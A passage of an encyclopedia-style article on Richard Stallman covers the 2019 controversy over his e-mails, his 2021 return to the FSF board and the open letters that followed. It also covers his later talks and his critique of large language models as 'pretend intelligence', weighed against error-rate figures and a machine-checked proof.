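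In a second note that day, Stallman said the press had totally mischaracterized his e-mails and that he had already called Epstein a "serial rapist". He added that he was sorry people felt hurt by what they believed he had said.

On 16 September Stallman resigned from MIT because of pressure over what he called "a series of misunderstandings and mischaracterizations". The FSF announced that he had also resigned as its president and from its board. GamingOnLinux (2019) printed both notices.

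### Complaints about his conduct

Thomas Bushnell, who had led work on the Hurd until 2003, agreed that some of the reporting was bad. He did not think Stallman had defended Epstein or said that the victim acted voluntarily. But he thought the reporting was nowhere near the most important problem. He blamed Stallman's behaviour over many years, and wrote that Stallman had had plenty of chances to learn when to keep quiet (Slashdot's *GNU's Former Kernel Maintainer Shares 'A Reflection'*). The law professor James Grimmelmann made a similar point in 2021, calling the e-mails only the trigger and saying that Stallman should have gone years earlier for creating a hostile environment for women (Grimmelmann, in *rm rms*).

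Much of the public evidence for this charge is testimony. One complaint appeared on Techrights (2024), a website that supports Stallman. An unnamed correspondent told the site that Stallman had been "hitting on women" at free software conferences, that many of them were uncomfortable, and that this was why the FSF had stopped publicizing his appearances. The site had no obvious motive to invent the story, but it is second-hand. The site's editor replied that the phrase usually means politely asking someone on a date.

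Some of Stallman's defenders have drawn on first-hand experience. Bonnie Dalzell, who worked at the AI Lab in 1975 and 1976, often talked with him late into the night, and wrote that no man there ever insulted or propositioned her (Techrights' *Bonnie B. Dalzell Explains Her Experience With Richard Stallman* (2024)). A former FSF system administrator, who had worked two doors from Stallman's office around 2000, defended his behaviour with women in a comment on the news site LWN, but also described an occasion when Stallman propositioned a friend who was staying overnight. Dalzell's experience is little evidence of what happened at conferences decades later. The administrator's account suggests that people could see the same behaviour and disagree about whether it was wrong.

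In April 2021 Stallman conceded part of the charge, writing that he had sometimes made people uncomfortable or offended them, "especially women". He said he had not done so by choice, because he did not understand the social cues. Gano noted that nobody had accused him of rape.

### The GNU maintainers and the FSF's voting members

On 7 October 2019, a group of GNU programmers published a *Joint statement on the GNU Project* (Courtès, Wurmus and colleagues) on the blog of Guix, GNU's package manager. Ludovic Courtès, who had started the initiative with Ricardo Wurmus, admitted when announcing the statement (Courtès, 2019) that they were "somewhat abusing" the blog for want of a better place. The 33 signers thanked Stallman for his decades of work but wrote that his behaviour had undermined a core value of GNU, "the empowerment of all computer users", by alienating many of the people GNU wanted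 to reach. They said he could not represent all of GNU and that its maintainers should decide together how to organize the project.

The signers included people who worked on Emacs, GCC, the C library and the Hurd. About a third described themselves as developers or speakers, not maintainers, so the common description of the group as "33 GNU maintainers" is slightly wrong. The signers did not get what they asked for, and Stallman stayed head of GNU.

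Stallman also kept some power at the FSF because he had resigned as a director but not as a voting member, which almost nobody noticed at the time. A small group of voting members, separate from the thousands of dues-paying associate members, elects the directors. In October 2019 the voting members were already discussing whether to bring him back. Kühn insisted that Stallman first apologize fully for his remarks about Giuffre and Minsky. The voting members removed Kühn from all his roles by a single vote. Kühn made this public in 2023 and said that Stallman was in the majority. Kühn acknowledged that there were other reasons for his removal and that he was giving only his side.

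Kühn based his demand partly on a misreading. He wrote that Stallman had accused Giuffre of an injustice for what she said in her deposition. In the e-mail Gano published, Stallman called the wording of the protest announcement an injustice and accepted Giuffre's account of the facts.

### The return and the two letters

On 21 March 2021 Stallman told LibrePlanet, the FSF's annual conference, that he was on the board again. According to It's FOSS, he expected some people to be happy and some disappointed. He added that he was not planning to resign a second time. Zini, a Debian developer, heard this as "a dangerous person making a power move".

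Two open letters followed on 23 March, first one against Stallman and then one supporting him. At 19:49 GMT, Schwan (2021) told KDE's programmers in *RMS and open letter* that people from GNOME and other projects had already signed the first letter. Stallman's supporters created the online repository for their reply at 20:23, according to the index Ecosyste.ms.

The sixteen organizers of the first letter included Matthew Garrett, a former FSF director, and Neil McGovern, the head of the GNOME Foundation. In *An open letter to remove Richard M. Stallman from all leadership positions*, De Blanc, Freitas, Garrett and colleagues (2021) called Stallman misogynist, ableist and transphobic. They demanded that he leave every leadership position, including in GNU, and that the whole FSF board resign. They also asked people to stop supporting the FSF, boycott its events and refuse to contribute to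 projects connected with it or Stallman. Mozilla, Creative Commons, the Tor Project and SUSE signed, as did two GNU projects, Mailman and Radio. A few individual signatories noted next to their names that they had just cancelled FSF memberships of 10 or 17 years.

Stallman's supporters wrote the second letter to urge the FSF to keep him, arguing that his critics had misrepresented him and taken his words out of context. Slashdot's *Richard Stallman's Return Denounced by the EFF, Tor Project, Mozilla* reported that on 29 March this letter had 3,632 individual signatures, against 2,812 individuals and 48 organizations for the first. By 24 April the first letter had reached 3,009 individuals and 61 organizations (Techrights, 2021). These counts show that the community was divided, but not what share of free software users held each view, since they include only those who chose to sign.

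Red Hat, a large GNU/Linux company, said it was "appalled" and suspended its funding of the FSF and FSF-hosted events (It's FOSS). The Software Freedom Conservancy, where Kühn worked, and the Free Software Foundation Europe, a separate organization, also distanced themselves from the FSF. Kat Walsh, a director who had voted against Stallman's return, resigned on 25 March. In April, Debian's developers voted on several possible responses and chose to issue no statement.

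The FSF said that direct corporate support made up less than 3% of its revenue in its latest financial year. It took in about $1.15 million in 2020, so companies could have withdrawn at most about $35,000. Its finances depended much more on individual members, some of whom cancelled their memberships.

On 12 April the board defended its decision. It said it had missed Stallman's wisdom and that nobody matched his historical, legal and technical knowledge of free software. It also said most directors thought his behaviour had become more moderate. It admitted that it had handled the news badly and that his announcement had surprised the FSF's staff.

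Stallman published his statement about social cues the same day. He regretted being tone-deaf about what Epstein had done to women, but still maintained that accusing Minsky of assault was unjust. Slashdot's *The FSF Doubles Down On Restoring RMS After His Non-Apology Apology* quotes ZDNet calling the statement a "non-apology apology". That description is fair if an apology means withdrawing the original argument, which he plainly did not intend to do.

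### The board since 2021

Soon after the announcement at LibrePlanet, the FSF gave its staff a seat on the board, which went to Ian Kelling, a systems administrator at the foundation. Since 2023, staff and associate members have also been able to nominate directors, but the voting members still choose them.

In October 2024 a semi-anonymous website, the "Stallman Report", revived the case against him and quoted Kühn heavily. Kühn thought its author had mixed fact with supposition and not researched it rigorously enough, and he repeated an offer to publicly discuss the events with the FSF's directors. The FSF reviewed its sitting directors in 2025, and Stallman kept his seat. Kelling became president the same year. In January 2026, when somebody at a talk asked Stallman about the events of 2019, he called them a misunderstanding (FOSS Force's *Seven Years After, Stallman Is Still Stallman*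 (2026)).

### What a movement may ask of its founder

Those who think Stallman's work should decide the matter can point out that the FSF has one purpose, that he defined it, and that his opinions about sexual ethics do not change the GPL. Nicholson argued that people who attribute those opinions to the FSF or GNU are making a mistake, and that the remedy for a bad argument is a better one. When leaders are removed under public pressure, other people also learn to keep quiet. Hannah Wolfman-Jones, who had recruited Stallman for a book, felt this when she was deciding whether to keep him on it. In *A Big Decision*, Wolfman-Jones (2020) wrote that the prospect of strangers smearing her online had "a real chilling effect".

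On the other side, May First, a technology cooperative that signed the first letter, held that a leader must be able to recognize and make up for the hurt he causes. Free software is already a radical cause, and Kühn thought one person cannot effectively promote two unrelated controversial causes at once. He concluded that leaders should hold back on other subjects, as he did himself. His argument is harder to answer because it does not depend on whether Stallman was right or on how anyone reads the e-mails. Kühn did not see this as a free speech issue, since Stallman could say what he liked without holding office.

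Kühn's argument justifies less than the letter's organizers demanded. It is a good reason not to have Stallman as president and chief spokesman, but a weaker reason to keep him from being one of several directors. It does not support a boycott of GNU projects, which would have hurt some of the programmers who had asked for new leadership in 2019.

The maintainers thanked Stallman but still wanted a change, while the board defended his return mainly by saying how useful he would be. Both were predicting whether he would attract more people and good ideas than he drove away. Neither published figures on volunteers gained or lost.

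## Speaker and writer since 2021, and his view of chatbots

Stallman still sits on the FSF's board and heads GNU, as "Chief GNUisance" according to his e-mail signature. He spends much of his time writing and giving talks. The largest part of his website is short political notes, which he usually updates every day. Most concern wars, elections and petitions to Congress, and some concern computing.

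After 2019 he appeared almost only at FSF events. By 2023 he was speaking in Europe again, and that year he gave a 25-minute keynote in Biel, Switzerland, for GNU's 40th birthday. He spoke in Bologna in 2024. *Richard Stallman to Speak in Oxford University Exactly a Day From Now* (Schestowitz, 2025) announced a lecture at the university's natural history museum on 24 April 2025, and about 50 people came. On 23 January 2026 he returned to an American campus, Georgia Tech in Atlanta, where he talked for 53 minutes and answered questions for nearly 90 more. *Three Months After Georgia Tech, Stallman Heads to UT Austin* (FOSS Force, 2026) announced a talk at the University of Texas that April. His latest long interview appears to be *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, which he gave to Hall by e-mail in August 2026.

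Stallman told Hall that established free software groups have trouble attracting new members. He also thought that a growing share of the people who write to him support software freedom as a principle, though his correspondents are not a random sample.

### Servers, phones and identity checks

Copyleft gives users control of the copies they have, but not of a program on somebody else's server. Stallman calls doing one's own computing on such a server "Service as a Software Substitute" (SaaSS). In March 2025 an Italian interviewer, Manuel Cuda, asked him about using OpenAI's models through the company's online interface. Stallman replied that this gives the user no program, only a place to send requests (Schestowitz (2025), in *Transcript of Richard Stallman's Interview With Manuel Cuda News in Italy*). If OpenAI released the code as free software, a customer could change a copy of it, but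 the copy on OpenAI's server would still do what OpenAI wanted. So he refuses SaaSS even when the program is free software.

Stallman does not object to editing Wikipedia, which he described in an e-mail as collaboration because people choose to contribute and the result is a free work. But he thought that ChatGPT's developers take advantage of its users when they make it learn from them.

Surveillance now takes up much of his speaking time. He does not carry a mobile phone, because phones track their owners and can listen to them. He told Hall that other parties could use the radio network to install modified software on some phones, making them appear to shut down while the microphone kept transmitting. He did not know whether such software could override airplane mode. A reader of Slashdot's *Richard Stallman Critiques AI, Connected Cars, Smartphones, and DRM* objected that a smartphone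 is only a small computer with a cellular modem, and suggested that he try the Librem 5, a phone designed for free software. This would answer part of his complaint, but a mobile network has to track a phone's approximate location to put calls through to it, whatever software the phone runs.

Cars with built-in internet connections also report where people go. Stallman doesn't own one, but he is looking for a mechanic to help him work out how to make "disconnected cars". He suggests wrapping metal sheets around the antennas, or perhaps just unscrewing them, and navigating with a separate GPS receiver.

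Stallman objects to the age verification systems that websites use because they collect enough data to identify the person. He contrasts them with a liquor store, where a clerk checks the age on a customer's identity card and records nothing. At Georgia Tech he complained that nobody had campaigned for a compromise that would let people prove they are adults without revealing who they are.

He lives by these views to an unusual degree. At 73 he is entitled to a discount card for Boston's trains and buses, but he pays full fare because the card would record every trip. He pays cash in shops, and for the past 15 years he has used bank cards only for airline tickets, since passengers have to identify themselves to board anyway. He buys those tickets by telephone because airline websites send nonfree programs to the browser, which he won't run.

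Stallman has never ordered anything over the internet, but friends occasionally order things for him in their own names, and he pays them back. He says they lose little privacy this way because they already order several times a week. That is probably true, but it means his way of life depends partly on other people continuing to order online.

### "Pretend intelligence"

Stallman was calling chatbots "bullshit generators" by 2023. At Georgia Tech he added "pretend intelligence", or PI. He has a page on his website of reasons not to use ChatGPT, and he has made the same argument in talks and interviews since. It has four steps:

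1. Intelligence is the ability to know or understand things, at least within some domain.
2. A large language model (LLM) arranges words according to what is likely to come next, without understanding what they mean.
3. An LLM therefore has no intelligence, even within a limited domain.
4. Because it does not understand its output, it cannot notice when that output is false, so nobody should trust it.

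In *Richard Stallman on ChatGPT*, a commenter replying to colesantiago quoted Stallman's ChatGPT page, which describes the chatbot's output as produced "with indifference to the truth". This is close to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which distinguishes a bullshitter, who does not care what the truth is, from a liar, who cares because he wants to hide it. The commenter thought the term unnecessarily harsh.

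Stallman cares about the name because he thinks it leads people to trust the programs. He told Cuda about a lawyer who asked a chatbot for relevant court decisions and filed the list it produced, but the cases did not exist. In Stallman's version, the lawyer reasoned that an artificial intelligence must know. In *Richard Stallman's Political Notes* in June 2026, Stallman (2026) suspected that calling the programs "bullshit generators" would turn away some of the people who ask them what plastic surgery to have. He may be right, but he offered no evidence that changing the name has this effect.

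He also avoids the term "AI" because people use it both for chatbots and for "bossware", the programs employers use to watch workers and give them orders. These do different kinds of harm, and using one word for both makes it harder to discuss either.

He does accept that some programs are intelligent, including the circuit analyser that he and Sussman wrote in the 1970s. He also includes programs that detect cancer in images, because he thinks they "really do understand something", and even the systems that social media companies use to predict what will hold people's attention. When Cuda asked about programs that write songs, Stallman was less sure, because a melody is neither true nor false and so he could not judge the program by whether its output was correct.

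### What the errors show

His warning about false statements still applies to some of the strongest models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often, when they fail to give the right answer, they guess wrongly instead of replying that they don't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

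Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of those 40, or about 24, and replies "I don't know" to the other 16. The second gives wrong answers to 4% of them, or one or two, and replies "I don't know" to the rest. Anyone who cannot check the answers has good reason to be wary of the first model.

But this range is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs inevitably make things up. The entry on artificial intelligence in the GNU Project's *Words to Avoid (or Use with Care)*, which *Artificial intelligence* reproduces in part, describes ChatGPT's unreliability as "an inherent limitation" of the approach, not a matter of implementation, and calls it "folly" to look to ChatGPT for a correct answer to any real question. If the limitation were inherent, there would be no reason to expect one LLM to answer "I don't know" far more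 often than another. The 4% figure suggests that how much a model guesses depends heavily on how its developers build and train it. It does not prove that Gemini 4 Argon can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. Fisher (2024) had already argued, in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, that LLMs need not bullshit if they have suitable guardrails.

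A defender of the word "bullshit" can reply that it does not refer to accuracy. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true, because its aim, if it has one, is to produce convincing text. No error rate could refute this, but for the same reason, calling the text bullshit does not indicate how often it will be wrong, which is what Stallman wants to warn people about.

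Mathematics is a harder test of his second premise. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

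Nobody has to trust the AI to accept such a proof, because the checker tests it regardless of how plausible the text sounds. So Stallman could still say that people should believe the checker and not the chatbot. But he cannot easily explain how a system with no grasp of mathematics could have found the proof. A checker can reject bad attempts, but there are far too many possible proofs to find a deep one by trying plausible-looking text at random.

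Stallman told Cuda that "we know how they work" and explained that an LLM looks at a lot of text and picks a word that would probably come next. This describes the task, but not everything a model may have to work out to do it well. Somebody predicting the next line of a correct proof would do much better by following the argument. We can't tell from this description whether a particular model does so.

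### Definition and fact

Part of this dispute is only about words. One Slashdot reader pointed out that the term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth, which defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. Minsky, the AI Lab's co-founder, helped write that proposal. By its definition, chatbots are a product of AI research whether or not they understand anything. Another reader thought "artificial intelligence" already meant "pretend intelligence". Stallman can define intelligence more strictly, but people who use the older definition are not taking part in a marketing campaign.

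"Understand" is also ambiguous. Stallman's examples suggest that he thinks a program understands a domain if it can reliably work things out there. As a third reader observed, many people use the word to mean holding an idea in conscious awareness. If Stallman meant that, he could deny that LLMs understand anything, however well they performed, but he would also have to deny that his circuit program understands anything, which he does not do.

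Under that standard, whether LLMs understand anything is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between domains and models. Stallman might say that the word fits his circuit program because it applied known laws, such as Ohm's law, in steps an engineer could follow. But the cancer detectors are typically neural networks that learn patterns from large numbers of images, and their developers often cannot say exactly how they reach an answer. If such a program understands cells because it classifies them well, it is hard to see why a model that proves new theorems understands no mathematics.

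Stallman allowed for this at Georgia Tech, where he said that a system which really understands statements in some domain may be real AI within it (FOSS Force). His third step is wrong because he applies this test to cancer detectors but not to LLMs. A weaker form of his practical advice still holds. A model can be good at mathematics and still invent a court case, so people should check its output when a mistake would matter, but they need not assume that all of it is worthless.

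### Free models and company servers

Stallman would reject ChatGPT even if it understood every word it produced, because its users cannot get a copy, not even an executable one, and so can neither study the program nor change it. He told Cuda that the name OpenAI was "two lies", and that the company should call itself OpenLLM and then SecretLLM, because it published no code at all. He exaggerated, since OpenAI had published the code for an early model, GPT-2, in 2019, along with its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its output.

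In January 2026 he said that, as far as he could tell, no LLM was free software. By August he had heard of one, which he did not name, that seemed to be free, "including the training inputs", and he told Hall he would call it free if this checked out. The training inputs matter because many companies let people download a model's weights but keep the training data to themselves. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so the data and the training programs are the closest thing an LLM has to source code.

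A free LLM on the user's own computer would meet Stallman's objections about control, though he added that being free would not make it intelligent. The largest models need far more memory than most people's computers have. He accepts that some of them may be practical to run only on a company's server, but he does not think this makes SaaSS any less unjust.

Julian Darley, a self-described "AI evangelist" who heard Stallman speak at Oxford, thought that AI tools also bring a kind of freedom, because they let more people write programs. Schestowitz (2025) reprinted his comment in *What Julian Darley Wrote About the Stallman Talk Regarding "AI" in Oxford*. Stallman has always had to explain how the right to change a program helps people who cannot program. He told Cuda that they can pool their money and hire someone. A chatbot that writes code could make this much cheaper, but if it runs on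 a company's server, people would depend on a program they cannot control to change their own software.

Darley also complained that Stallman never defined "freedom". The complaint is fair for a lecture that ranged from cloud computing to cash, but Stallman does define freedom precisely for software, through the four freedoms.

### Laws, not licences

Stallman told Cuda that LLMs may be tolerable "provided that nobody believes what they say." He wants a law requiring anyone who publishes text written even partly by an LLM to label it and warn readers not to assume it is true. Such a label would have helped the judge in the case of the invented decisions. But the law would also require the warning on an LLM-written proof that had been machine-checked, and if most documents carried the warning, people would probably stop noticing it.

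He also wants governments to ban harmful uses such as deepfakes and recommendation systems designed to keep people on a platform. He opposes the "ethical" software licences that some programmers have adopted to forbid certain uses. In FOSS Force's *Richard Stallman Talks Red Hat, AI, and Ethical Software Licenses* (2023), he argued that licences are too weak to do this, and that it is undemocratic for a private developer to decide what other people may do. Such a licence would also violate freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

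A reader replied that the GPL restricts people too. It does, but its conditions apply to distributing a program, and anyone may run it for any purpose. Stallman's position is consistent on this point, but it leaves users unprotected where legislatures fail to act.

Stallman is not known to have said whether AI could cause human extinction. Danaylov (2016), in *Richard Stallman on Free Software*, listed AI and the "technological singularity" (a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outruns human control) among the subjects of an hour-long interview, but did not summarize Stallman's answers. His low opinion of LLMs does not show what he thinks about the risk of extinction, because he believes that other programs can be intelligent.
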